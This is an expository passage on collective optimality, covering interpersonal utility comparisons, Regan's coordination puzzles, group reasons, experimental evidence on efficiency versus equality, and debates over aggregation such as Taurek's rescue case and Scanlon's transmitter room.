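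The economist Yew-Kwang Ng prefers to compare happiness more directly. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he defends such comparisons using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest difference each person can notice counts as one unit, the town has a common scale. But people who notice finer differences would then have more units at stake, much as a drinker with a sharper palate could tell apart more of the thousand cups of coffee. We would need a further argument to show that their happiness should count for more.

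In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel defends Harsanyi's claim that a broadly utilitarian theory must hold even if nobody's well-being is comparable with anybody else's. A price list converts kilograms of apples and litres of milk into one sum of money, although nobody can say whether a kilogram is more than a litre. Weights could likewise convert Ana's well-being and Ben's into contributions to the general good. But a town that wants to treat its citizens equally still has to choose the weights, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weights are fair.

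Nebel is also cautious about the idea of total well-being. We can add lengths because placing two rods end to end makes a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. In *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), Nebel looks for a similar operation for well-being, such as joining periods within a life or placing whole lives one after another. He finds that every candidate commits us to highly controversial claims about what is good. A group can therefore follow a formula that adds numbers without having shown that there is a quantity of well-being to maximise.

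### What would follow for a group's values

If the premises were all true and the town had agreed on its weights, the theorem would determine the form of its ranking. This would be useful because a town that ranked plans by a product of utilities, or by the position of its worst-off citizen, would have to reject at least one premise, and could then consider which one to reject.

But Pareto indifference already excludes much of what the citizens disagree about. Suppose two charters would leave everyone equally well off, but one protects liberty better. A town that values liberty for its own sake will prefer that charter, and so will reject Pareto indifference. The LessWrong post replies that a group may use such a preference to break ties, but that a stronger preference could lead it to overrule its members. The town might choose the freer charter even if the other were slightly better for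 everybody. But that is what it means to value liberty as more than a means to well-being, and the theorem gives the town no reason to stop valuing it that way.

The result is different if the utilities express the citizens' value judgements. Ana might rank lotteries between charters by how much liberty they would protect, regardless of how they would affect her own life. The town would then be adding up moral opinions, and the option with the highest total could leave everyone worse off than another option would. The theorem would then support a compromise between people's values that gives total welfare no special weight.

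The theorem is also about the group's ranking. It applies to a council that must choose between budgets, but it does not require Ana to adopt the council's ranking as her own or put it above everything else she cares about. She could help choose the weights, accept the result as the town's policy, and still believe that liberty matters most.

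## What is best for all together and what each person ought to do

Some groups can miss their best outcome even when every member adopts the group's ranking and always chooses the best act open to her by that ranking. Ana and Ben would reach theirs in the case of the broken ditch. Ana stays at home only because she is thinking of her own well-being. If both farmers aimed at the highest total, each would repair the ditch whatever the other did, because repairing it would raise the total from 11 to 12 if the other helped and from 4 to 11 if the other did not.

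### Two buttons

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines a world with only two people, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button that he can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the total value of each outcome, regardless of who benefits.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

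If neither man pushes, Whiff has done the best he could given what Poof did, because pushing alone would have turned 6 into 0. The same is true of Poof. Yet they could have had 10 if both had pushed. Under *act utilitarianism*, the theory that a person should do whatever has the best results in the circumstances, neither man acts wrongly, whether both push or neither does. Following the theory therefore allows the best joint pattern (the best combination of everyone's actions) but does not guarantee it.

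In a chapter of Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), the philosophers Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen describe a more realistic case. Two neighbouring countries face rising seas. If both build seawalls, nobody has to move. If both relocate people inland, the result is worse but tolerable. If only one builds a wall, the water comes in along the neighbour's coast, and the money is wasted.

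Requiring each person to do his part in the best joint pattern, whatever anyone else does, can make the outcome worse. Whiff would always push, and if Poof didn't, the outcome would be worth 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed. With higher stakes, that could be a catastrophe. Asking "What if everyone did the same?" doesn't solve the problem either, because the best pattern may require two people in identical positions to act differently. In another of Regan's examples, the outcome is worth 4 if only one person pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does.

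### Moral harmony as a test

The *principle of moral harmony* is the claim that if everyone in a group follows the correct morality, the group achieves the best outcome open to it. If the principle is true, act utilitarianism is false or at least incomplete, because Whiff and Poof can both follow it and get only 6. Baum (2025) writes in *Doing Wrong with Others* that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hardly questioned the principle until the second half of the twentieth century. He cites Jeremy Bentham and Hector-Neri Castañeda among the writers who relied on it.

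One argument for the principle is that the point of morality is to coordinate people's behaviour for the good of all. If so, rules are bad when a group that fully obeys them falls short of that good. Regan relies on two intuitions he finds equally compelling: that each person should do the best he can in his circumstances, and that any group should do the best it can in its own. If no theory can satisfy both, he thinks we may have to give up the idea that morality is about producing good results.

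Derek Parfit proposed a related test in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* if people are certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. Self-interest is self-defeating in this way when Ana and Ben both stay at home. Parfit did not think this refuted self-interest as a theory of individual rationality, but a morality is supposed to guide all of us. In a later passage that Mark Budolfson quotes in Campbell and Torpman's collection, Parfit wrote that self-defeating moral principles "clearly fail, and condemn themselves".

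Parfit's test is easier to pass than moral harmony. In the button case, act utilitarianism passes Parfit's test because Whiff and Poof can both follow the theory and get 10, but it fails moral harmony because they can also both follow it and get 6.

Fred Feldman, who named the principle of moral harmony in 1980, argued that it is false. Anyone confident in the view that each person should do the best she can may treat the button case as a counterexample to the principle instead of to that view. *Cooperation, ‘Ought Morally’, and Principles of Moral Harmony* argues that such cases give no reason to abandon the view, and that adding a duty to cooperate creates new problems. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward starts from utilitarian premises but concludes that act utilitarianism cannot be a complete account of moral reasons, because people who think about their options collectively can sometimes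 reach better outcomes than strict act utilitarians.

Budolfson goes further than Feldman and argues that every plausible morality is sometimes self-defeating. In one of his examples, 1,000 people in separate booths each choose A or B. If all choose A, each gains 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each gains 100. Otherwise, those who choose A gain 10 and those who choose B lose 100,000. He thinks morality requires everyone to choose A, because each person can foresee that the others will avoid the risk.

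This is convincing if people care only about themselves. But for someone who counts everybody's good equally, A is risky too. If she chooses A and the other 999 choose B, each of them loses 100,000. Even a one-in-500 chance that all the others will choose B makes B the better bet. The example therefore works against an impartial morality only if people are almost certain that somebody else will choose A. Such certainty is more plausible in Budolfson's example of a stampede. Everyone would be safer if the whole crowd stopped at once, but a person who stops alone is trampled and helps nobody.

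### Requiring more than the right act

Regan proved that no theory of the usual kind can guarantee the best result both for each person who follows it and for everyone who follows it together. Such theories pick out some of the acts available to a person and require only that he do one of them. If Poof does not push, the theory must require Whiff not to push either, since pushing would make things worse. Likewise, it must require Poof not to push if Whiff does not. So when neither pushes, both have followed the theory, and the outcome is 6.

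Regan concluded that a theory must require something besides an act. His *cooperative utilitarianism* tells each person to be willing to cooperate, find out who else is willing, work out how the rest will behave, and then do their part in the best plan for the willing group. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they push. If only Whiff is willing, he leaves his button alone and secures 6. If neither is willing and neither pushes, neither has followed the theory, so the poor result does not count against the theory.

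Regan's theory seems circular, because Whiff has to know whether Poof is cooperating, and that depends partly on what Poof finds out about Whiff. Regan thought he could answer this objection, and he devoted the most difficult chapters of his book to it. His theory also gives him little basis for criticising two unwilling men who leave their buttons alone. He can criticise their attitudes, but he has to admit that each did the right thing with his button.

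In 2015 the philosopher Felix Pinkert proposed a different addition. Besides acting for the best as things are, a person must also be someone who would do his part if the others did theirs. Whiff fails this requirement if he would have left his button alone even if Poof had pushed. If both men meet it, and each would respond to the other, leaving the buttons alone is no longer the best either can do, because if Whiff pushed, Poof would follow, and they would get 10.

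Bykvist and Jensen object that repairs of this kind change the example, in which neither man's choice depends on the other's. If the two sit in sealed rooms, Whiff cannot respond to what Poof does. He would push when Poof pushes only if he would push whatever Poof did, and pushing is wrong if Poof does not push. Whiff's readiness to cooperate also achieves nothing if Poof will not respond to it, since the best available result is still 6.

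Suppose that becoming ready to cooperate takes effort worth 1 unit from each man. Two men who prepare to cooperate and then push get 8, while two who simply push get 10. Bykvist and Jensen point out that the best joint pattern would then be to push without adopting the cooperative attitude. This objection applies to Regan's procedure as well as Pinkert's requirement. It is less serious where the stakes are high, because an hour's negotiation is a small burden compared with a flooded coast.

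### Judging an act before others have chosen

Baum's *multi-agent consequentialism* draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on one another. Act utilitarianism tells Whiff what to do once Poof's choice is fixed. If it is not fixed, each of Whiff's acts has two possible results, and the theory needs a way to compare them. Baum considers several, and four of them give these verdicts in the button case:

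| How to judge an act | Push | Do not push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of its possible results | 10 | 6 | Push |
| Its best possible result | 10 | 6 | Push |
| Its expected value at even odds | 5 | 3 | Push |
| Its worst possible result | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Under any of the first three rules, both men push and get 10. But if Poof ignores the rule and doesn't push, Whiff still follows it and gets 0.

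These rules do not always lead a group to its best outcome either. If each person in Budolfson's booths is equally likely to choose A or B, the chance that 999 others will all choose B is negligible. A then has the higher expected value, so everyone chooses it and gets 99 instead of 100. Baum argues that an improved consequentialism can secure harmony in a broad class of cases but must fail in others, and that this is no reason to give up consequentialism.

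### When each acts rightly and all act wrongly

In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) argued that Regan's theory was unnecessary. Act consequentialists could simply add to their own theory that *we* act rightly if we produce the best outcome we could. When neither man pushes, each acts rightly, but they act wrongly together. These claims are consistent, just as a group can be strong though each of its members is weak. Parfit compared the individuals to rooks, which can move only along the rows and columns of the table. Only the two together can move diagonally, like a queen, from 6 to 10.

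He also thought the button case was easy in practice. Each man can predict that the other will aim for 10, because it stands out as the best outcome. But the outcome that stands out is not always the best. In another of Parfit's examples, two rescuers who cannot communicate each choose A, B or C. They save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and nobody if their choices differ. Nothing distinguishes B from C, so two sensible rescuers would probably both choose A and save one person fewer than they could have.

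Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, agrees that a group can act wrongly when no member does. On his view, Whiff and Poof together have a decisive reason to push, even if both are too stubborn to do so. He thinks the result was within their control, so it is not enough to call it unfortunate, as one might a flood. He also thinks it is not enough to criticise their characters, since what they did seems wrong too.

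Dietz attributes such reasons to any set of people who could make and carry out an agreement, whether or not they are organised as a group agent. This account fits the two countries with a shared coast. It less clearly fits Whiff and Poof as Regan describes them, because two people who cannot influence each other cannot make an agreement. If they can do nothing together, it is hard to see how they could have a reason to push together.

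### Whether a group's reason passes to its members

Suppose two people ought to paint a house together, and one is supposed to mix the paint. If her partner quits and she cannot finish alone, Dietz thinks she no longer has any reason to mix it. The philosopher Christopher Woodard holds that a person can still have some reason to do her part even when others will not cooperate. He appeals to Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. If Jim refuses, their captor, Pedro, will kill all twenty. Woodard thinks Jim still has some reason to do his part in the pattern where neither man shoots anyone. But the ordinary reason against killing may explain Jim's reluctance just as well.

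Dietz also argues that a leftover reason could lead to disaster. Suppose a million lives are at risk. If both men push their buttons, everyone survives. If neither pushes, a hundred people survive, and if only one pushes, nobody does. Together the men have a reason to push as strong as a reason to save a million lives. Suppose Poof will not push and Whiff inherits even a thousandth of that reason. His share is then as strong as a reason to save 1,000 lives, which outweighs his reason to save 100 by not pushing. This implies that he should push, even though everyone would die. Woodard could set an upper limit on the inherited reason, but Dietz thinks any particular limit would be arbitrary.

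Dietz therefore proposes that a group's reason passes to a member only if the group will act on it once she does her part. If Poof is going to push, Whiff inherits a reason to push too. But Whiff already had his own reason, since pushing would raise the outcome from 0 to 10. It would be a mistake to count the same good twice. He concludes that a group's reasons to do good might never change what its members ought to do.

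This makes Dietz's account much less useful to anyone deciding what to do. He quotes the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who doubts that it means anything to say a group did wrong if none of its members had a reason to act differently. He replies that what groups ought to do matters in itself, and that people who follow the collective principle as well as act consequentialism will get 10 rather than 6. The reply is fair, but the benefit comes from people using the group's aim to guide their own choices, and he doesn't explain how they should do this when they are unsure what the others will do.

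Other kinds of group reason can affect what individuals have reason to do. Suppose two gunmen each fire a bullet that alone would have killed their victim. Neither changes whether the victim dies, but together they kill him, and Dietz thinks this gives each a reason not to take part. A group can also have a reason to do what is better for all its members. Suppose Ana and Ben will both do better if they repair the ditch together than if neither does. This gives Ana a reason to help, which might outweigh the advantage of staying at home, but only if Ben is going to help too.

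### Where the ranking comes from

Under the principle of moral harmony, a group should reach its best outcome, so the principle can't be applied without a ranking of outcomes. Regan explicitly takes no view on which results are good, and Bykvist and Jensen note that the numbers need not measure well-being. If the two countries cared more about an unspoiled coastline than about letting people stay in their homes, the best joint pattern would be for both to relocate. If one cared more about the coastline and the other more about the homes, they would have no shared ranking for judging which pattern was best.

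A perfectly harmonious morality can be vile, just as a coherent ranking can, because when everyone obeys it, the outcome is best only by that morality's own standard. Ana, Ben and Carla therefore cannot use moral harmony to decide whether to put liberty, equality or security first.

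## Whether people value the collective optimum for its own sake

Ana, Ben and Carla might agree on a ranking more easily if they all cared about the town's total well-being. The weakest of the three claims about collective optimality is that people value what is best for the group, and experiments can test it. But Ana may support a plan that makes the town richer only because she expects a share, wants her neighbours to think well of her or hopes for a favour in return.

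### What would count as evidence

Better evidence would come from a person who gives up something of her own, or accepts less equality, to increase the group's total when nobody will reward her or find out. Even then, she might have another unselfish motive. Suppose Ana chooses once, in secret, among four ways of sharing money with Ben and Carla.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total | Lowest payment | Largest gap |
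|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep most | $10 | $4 | $4 | $18 | $4 | $6 |
| Equal shares | $6 | $6 | $6 | $18 | $6 | $0 |
| Highest minimum | $8 | $7 | $9 | $24 | $7 | $2 |
| Largest total | $8 | $20 | $3 | $31 | $3 | $17 |

Only the last choice would show that Ana puts the total first, because it costs her $2 and leaves Carla with less than any other option does. If Ana could choose only between keeping most for herself and the highest minimum, choosing the highest minimum would show much less about her motives. That option has a larger total, pays the worst-off person more and leaves a smaller gap, so she could choose it for any of those three reasons.

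People can also mix these motives. Suppose someone ignores her own interests and gives the lowest payment a weight of δ and the total a weight of 1 − δ. She prefers the largest total to the highest minimum only if

3δ + 31(1 − δ) > 7δ + 24(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be below 7/11, or about 64%. She never chooses equal shares, because the highest minimum is better on both counts.

### Sharing money in the laboratory

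Around 2000, two influential economic models explained generosity by assuming that people dislike unequal payments. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin tested such models with simple games and found that participants cared more about raising everyone's payments, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. In an earlier version, *Social Preferences* (2000), they called this pattern "quasi-maximin". It combines concern for the total with concern for the worst off, like the weighted sum above.

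Participants made real sacrifices, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim. But they became less willing to sacrifice for a fair outcome when others would not do the same, and they sometimes punished unfair behaviour. Someone who cared only about the total in a single game would have no reason to punish anyone, since punishment reduces the total.

Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, removed this complication by having participants make a single decision about how to distribute money. They compared the motives of increasing the total (*efficiency*), raising the lowest payment, and reducing inequality. A combination of efficiency, concern for the worst off and selfishness could explain most of the choices. The two models of inequality aversion missed important patterns, and the more successful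 one seemed to do well only where it predicted the same choices as concern for the worst off.

The participants, however, were economics and business students. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt pointed out that such students had chosen their subject and had learned in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. They found that non-economists cared much less about efficiency. The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that some people value a larger total, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many do.

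### Trading equality for a larger total in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this trade-off, concluded that the source of an inequality matters much more to people than the cost of removing it. The study used representative samples totaling more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, surveyed through the Gallup World Poll in 2018. Each participant acted as a *spectator*, deciding how to divide a real $6 bonus (adjusted for local prices) between two workers and receiving none of it.

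The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had given one worker the whole bonus. The second was the same, except that half of any money taken from the winner would be lost. In the third, the more productive worker had earned the bonus, and no money would be lost in moving it. The table gives the average inequality spectators chose, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. Inequality is the difference between the two payments divided by their sum, so it is 0 for equal shares and 1 if one worker gets everything.

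| Situation | Leave it alone | Share some | Equalise | Average inequality chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 | 0.366 |
| Luck, with a cost | $6 and $0 | $3.60 and $1.20 | $2 and $2 | 0.417 |
| Merit | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 | 0.678 |

The cost raised accepted inequality by only 0.05, although equalising now destroyed a third of the money. *Fairness Across the World* (2020) reports draft results with the same effect for cost but an effect of 0.26 for merit, compared with 0.31 here. In both sets of results, merit mattered at least five times as much as cost. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, and AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* summarises its conclusion in the same terms.

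A spectator who cared only about the total would always leave the money alone when moving it was costly. Each choice counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.417 means that at most about 42% did this and most people gave up part of the total. Many of those who left the money alone would probably have done the same without the cost, because they thought the winner was entitled to keep it.

Spectators who equalise in the second situation could be concerned for the worst off, or they could believe that luck is an unfair basis for pay. In the third situation, the losing worker again has nothing and helping her is free, yet spectators leave far more inequality. People who cared only about the worst off would equalise there too, so many must be judging whether the winner deserves the money.

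People who redistribute money at a loss could still be maximising total well-being, if an extra dollar benefits a worker more when she has less. If each worker's well-being were the square root of her bonus, leaving $6 with one worker would produce about 2.4 units of well-being, equalising the bonuses about 2.8, and sharing some of the money about 3.0. A spectator who maximised well-being would then share some of the money despite the loss. But the workers presumably have other income, so the first few dollars of a bonus are unlikely to be worth so much more to them than the next few. The experiment is therefore reasonably good evidence that most people do not put total well-being first, at least when small sums are at stake.

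Differences between countries in the effect of the cost of redistribution were fairly small. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost led people to accept more inequality in about a third of the 60 countries. It also describes an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden that compared the United States and Norway. Merit raised accepted inequality by about 0.20 among Americans and 0.15 among Norwegians. The same 50% loss had no significant effect in the United States and only a weak one in Norway.

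Future business leaders responded very differently. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, gave a similar choice to 271 Cornell MBA students during mandatory classes. When luck decided who won, the students chose an average inequality of 0.43, and a 50% loss raised this by 0.21, about four times the effect in the 60-country study. Undergraduate business students showed the same pattern. These results fit Fehr and colleagues' criticism, but they don't show whether business schools teach people to value efficiency or attract those who already do.

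### Sacrificing one person to save five

Spectators give up other people's money, but researchers can use moral dilemmas to test whether people think a larger total justifies killing someone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 website visitors for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). Each visitor considered three cases in which a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man intervenes.

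| Case | What the man can do | Average share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the car to a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it to a track that leads back to the five, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person into its path | 51% |

The percentages are averages of the countries' results, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. The numbers of lives saved and lost are the same in all three dilemmas, so someone who cared only about the number of survivors would give the same answer to each. The fall from 81% to 51% suggests that many people also object to using someone as a means or to attacking him physically. The dilemmas therefore test how people weigh the number of lives saved against a reluctance to do certain kinds of harm, not how much they care about equality or the worst off.

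The participants were volunteers. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered a further survey, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college, so the study's figures are a poor estimate of what whole populations think. The consistent order is more reliable, because smaller studies had found much the same order.

Reputation may also affect the answers. Other research has found that people trust someone less if she endorses such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues found more support for sacrifice in countries where people have more chances to form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that people risk more by holding an unpopular opinion where friends are hard to replace. If so, the answers may understate how much people care about saving more lives. But the participants gave up nothing themselves, so their answers are weaker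 evidence of impartial concern than a substantial gift to strangers would be.

### Greene's common currency

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene thinks people share enough impartial concern to settle moral disputes between groups. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), he argues that each group's morality helps its members cooperate but can set them against other groups. A group that appeals to its own rights or traditions is unlikely to persuade people who do not already accept them, so the groups need a *common currency*, a measure they can all use to compare what is at stake.

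Greene proposes happiness, understood broadly as the quality of people's experience. His argument has three steps:

1. Everyone values happiness to some extent. If someone keeps asking why her job, home or health matters, she will usually arrive at how life feels for her or for someone else.
2. Everyone can understand impartiality, the idea that one person's happiness does not matter more than another's just because of whose it is. Many traditions have some version of the Golden Rule.
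3. Together, these ideas supply a standard that members of any group can apply: choose whatever produces the most happiness, counting everyone equally.

Greene defends this standard as the best common ground available. He does not claim that it is the moral truth or that happiness is all people value, so his proposal is harder to refute. Ana can accept that happiness matters and still put liberty first.

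But if she values liberty for its own sake, a measure of happiness will record only part of what she would lose under a charter that put security first. She might still accept the measure to keep the peace, as a trader accepts money only for what it buys. So even the success of Greene's proposal would not show that people value the greatest total of happiness for its own sake.

The second step is also open to doubt, because people can understand impartiality without caring impartially. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries and documented how altruism depends on a person's relationship to those she could help. How far people's concern extends beyond those close to them varies with age, religiosity and how their societies are organised. The spectators in *Fairness Across the World* could not show such partiality, because both workers were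 strangers to them. Someone who divides a stranger's bonus fairly may still put her own children far ahead of other people's.

### Whether sacrifice reveals impartial concern

Greene's research on dilemmas seems to support the idea that people share a capacity for impartial reasoning. On his account, a quick emotional reaction makes people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge, while slower reasoning about harms and benefits favours saving the five. If people in many countries can reason this way, they may also be able to use his common currency.

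The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues object that a person could approve of the sacrifice because harming someone does not bother her much, rather than because she cares impartially about everyone. In their study *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas …* (2015), participants who were more willing to sacrifice one person in such dilemmas tended to show more psychopathic traits, give less to charity and identify less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely to make the demanding judgements typical of utilitarians, such as that people should make large sacrifices to help distant strangers.

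Kahane and colleagues later proposed that utilitarian thinking has two separate parts: *instrumental harm*, a willingness to hurt some people to benefit a larger number, and *impartial beneficence*, a concern for everyone's good, including that of strangers, even when it requires personal sacrifice. A person can have either without the other. The dilemmas measure instrumental harm, but the claim that people value the collective optimum depends mainly on impartial beneficence.

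Greene replied in a 2018 paper with the psychologist Paul Conway and others. They compared dilemmas in which harm produces a better result with dilemmas in which it doesn't. Someone who doesn't mind harm will accept it in both, while someone who cares about the result will accept it only when it does more good. They separated these tendencies statistically and found that accepting sacrifices partly reflects moral concern for the greater good, and that its link with antisocial traits mainly reflects weak aversion to harm.

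Both sides may be partly right. Kahane's results compare people with one another, and show that those readiest to sacrifice one person are not especially generous. Nearly everyone could still care somewhat about the number of deaths. Indifference to harm does not explain why 81% would divert the car, since an indifferent person would have no reason to touch the switch. But wanting to save five people by sacrificing one is much less than a settled concern for everyone's well-being.

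### How much the total counts

Many people seem to care about producing larger benefits or saving more lives, but this concern is usually weak when acting on it requires accepting an unfair distribution of money. Most people also want to help the worst off, reward work, respond to how others behave, avoid certain ways of harming people and favour those close to them. Business students give total benefit more weight than most people do, but the MBA students still redistributed some of the money.

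None of these experiments shows that people value the total for its own sake. Suppose Ana cares equally about Ben, Carla and herself, and wants Ben and Carla to have more money for their own sakes. She will choose the largest total from the first table, but only because it is the sum of what she wants for three people. Someone who valued the total itself would make the same choice, so an observer cannot tell the two apart by their choices. If Ana were drafting the charter, she might say that people matter for their own sake and leave out the collective optimum.

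## Whether the collective optimum should outrank every other value

Ana could value the town's total well-being for its own sake and still put liberty above it. The boldest claim about collective optimality is that she would be wrong to, because what is best for the group should prevail over everything else. A defender can argue for this in three steps:

1. A measure of what is best for the group can include every other value.
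2. A group that lets a rival value override the optimum ends up worse off.
3. A rational group therefore puts the optimum first.

Harsanyi's theorem cannot replace this argument, because it concerns only the form of a group's ranking, not how much authority that ranking should have.

### Counting other values within the optimum

Economists have a standard way to include equality in a measure of welfare. Suppose Ana earns $10,000 and Ben $90,000, and their town measures its welfare by adding the square roots of their incomes, which gives 100 + 300 = 400. If each earned $40,000, the sum would also be 400. The town would therefore give up as much as $20,000 of its $100,000 to make incomes equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that economists use the share a society would give up, here a fifth, as an index of inequality.

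The town might take square roots only because an extra dollar benefits a poor person more than a rich one, in which case equality is just a means to greater well-being. But if the numbers already measure well-being, taking their square roots makes equality part of what the town is trying to maximise.

The same is true of liberty. If the measure counts liberty only as a means to well-being, Ana will reply that it leaves out what she values. If it counts liberty for its own sake, she can give liberty so much weight that it always outweighs other values, and Carla can do the same for security. Both would then put "the optimum" first and still disagree about the charter, because a measure broad enough to include every value doesn't determine which one should prevail.

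A defender can reply that even a broad measure sets some limits, because anyone who uses it must count everybody's liberty and trade values off consistently. But Ana, Ben and Carla could all do this and still keep their rankings.

Some values are also hard to include in a collective optimum at all. Suppose the police could prevent two wrongful detentions by knowingly locking up one innocent man. A measure that counts each wrongful detention as equally bad favours locking him up. Someone who thinks the police must never do this treats liberty as a limit on what the police may do, rather than something to maximise. The measure could give extra weight to an officer's own wrongs in her decisions. But then different officers would rank the same outcomes differently, and the group would have no single optimum to put first.

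People who agree on what to count can still disagree about how to combine it. An example from the encyclopedia can be adapted to two charters, with scores for each person's liberty and security under each charter.

| Charter | Ana's liberty | Ana's security | Ben's liberty | Ben's security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

| Measure | First charter | Second charter | Better charter |
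|---|---|---|---|
| Add each person's scores, then add the two people | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Add each person's scores, then take the worse-off person | 2 | 3 | Second |
| Take each person's lower score, then add the two people | 3 | 2 | First |
| Take each person's lower score, then take the worse-off person | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Each of these is a measure of what is best for the group. Choosing one means deciding whether security can make up for a lack of liberty, and whether Ben's gain can make up for Ana's loss.

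### Whether a group can be worse off

The second premise is most convincing when overriding the optimum leaves every member worse off. Parfit argued that repeatedly refusing to add up small benefits can have this result. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a blog post, discusses his example of a community of a million people that can give either one person an extra year of life or everyone an extra minute. If the community faces this choice a million times and helps a different person each time, everyone gains a year. If it always chooses the extra minute, everyone gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years.

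A commenter on the post agrees that the community should not choose the extra year a million times, but it does not follow that choosing it once is wrong. The argument therefore works better for a lasting policy that burdens everyone in turn. If the burden always falls on the same minority, the total can rise while those people only lose.

Rawls thought that utilitarians overlook the difference between a single person and a society. A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health later, because the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, in which one person may bear the burden and another get the benefit. Pettit (2005), in *Rawls's political ontology*, quotes Rawls's charge that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

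The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same criticism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When a society sacrifices one person for others, he argued, no larger being makes the sacrifice for its own good. Rawls responded to the problem by looking for principles that everyone would accept under suitable conditions, whereas Nozick held that individual rights forbid imposing such sacrifices at all. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces this difference to their views about which aspects of being a person matter morally. The separateness of persons may therefore be a reason to reject the sum, but it does not determine what should replace it.

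The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* offers utilitarians a reply that doesn't require imagining society as one big person. They can start from the principle that it is rational to minimize losses, whoever bears them. Individual prudence is the special case in which only one person is affected. To resist this, Rawls and Nozick must hold that a gain can make up for a loss only within a single life. That is hard to accept without exceptions, since delaying Ana by a minute seems justified if it saves Ben's life. A milder view allows comparing one person's loss with another's but not adding up the losses of several people.

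### Taurek's rescue case

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, applied the milder view to saving lives. Someone owns a drug that six dying people need. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think the owner should save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each a 50% chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

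Taurek first imagines that David owns the drug. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose his own life, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek therefore thinks David may save himself. He then argues that if David may make this choice, another owner may make it on David's behalf. He concludes that an owner with no special obligations has no duty to save the five.

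In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questioned the inference from what David may do to what the other owner may do. He used Taurek's example of a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm. Taurek thinks the second stranger may save his own arm, and concludes that a third party may save it for him. Parfit replied that the third party would not lose an arm by saving the life. A person can be entitled to refuse a great sacrifice without a bystander being entitled to refuse it for him. Parfit also thought that equal concern for each person favours the larger group, because if each counts for one, more people count for more.

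Saving the larger group also has the advantage if the six choose a policy before they know who will need the whole dose. Each would have a five-in-six chance of survival if the owner saved the larger group, but only a one-in-two chance if he tossed a coin. This is a good reason to adopt the policy in advance, though it may not persuade David if he already knows he is the one who needs it all.

Henning describes other responses, including a weighted lottery, which would give the five a better chance than David. Some critics of adding hold that numbers matter for another reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for example, argued that David's claim balances the claim of one of the five, so if the owner tossed a coin, he would be ignoring the other four. More recently, Zhang (2024) has tried to make the numbers count "without directly counting the numbers". A person can therefore save the five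 without accepting that the largest total always comes first.

### The man in the transmitter room

Scanlon used another case, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), to ask whether many small losses can outweigh a great one. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks, but his injury will not get worse. Rescuers cannot free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match with an hour left is on the air.

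If waiting would cost Jones a million units of well-being and an interruption would cost each viewer one unit, waiting produces more total well-being whenever more than a million people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Bertram jokes that some Harvard philosophers might agree, but doubts that most people would.

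Some defenders of adding up losses accept the result. *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation* quotes the philosopher Alastair Norcross's view that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent some finite number of headaches. His view is consistent, but it won't convince anyone who is more confident that the station should rescue Jones than that losses always add up.

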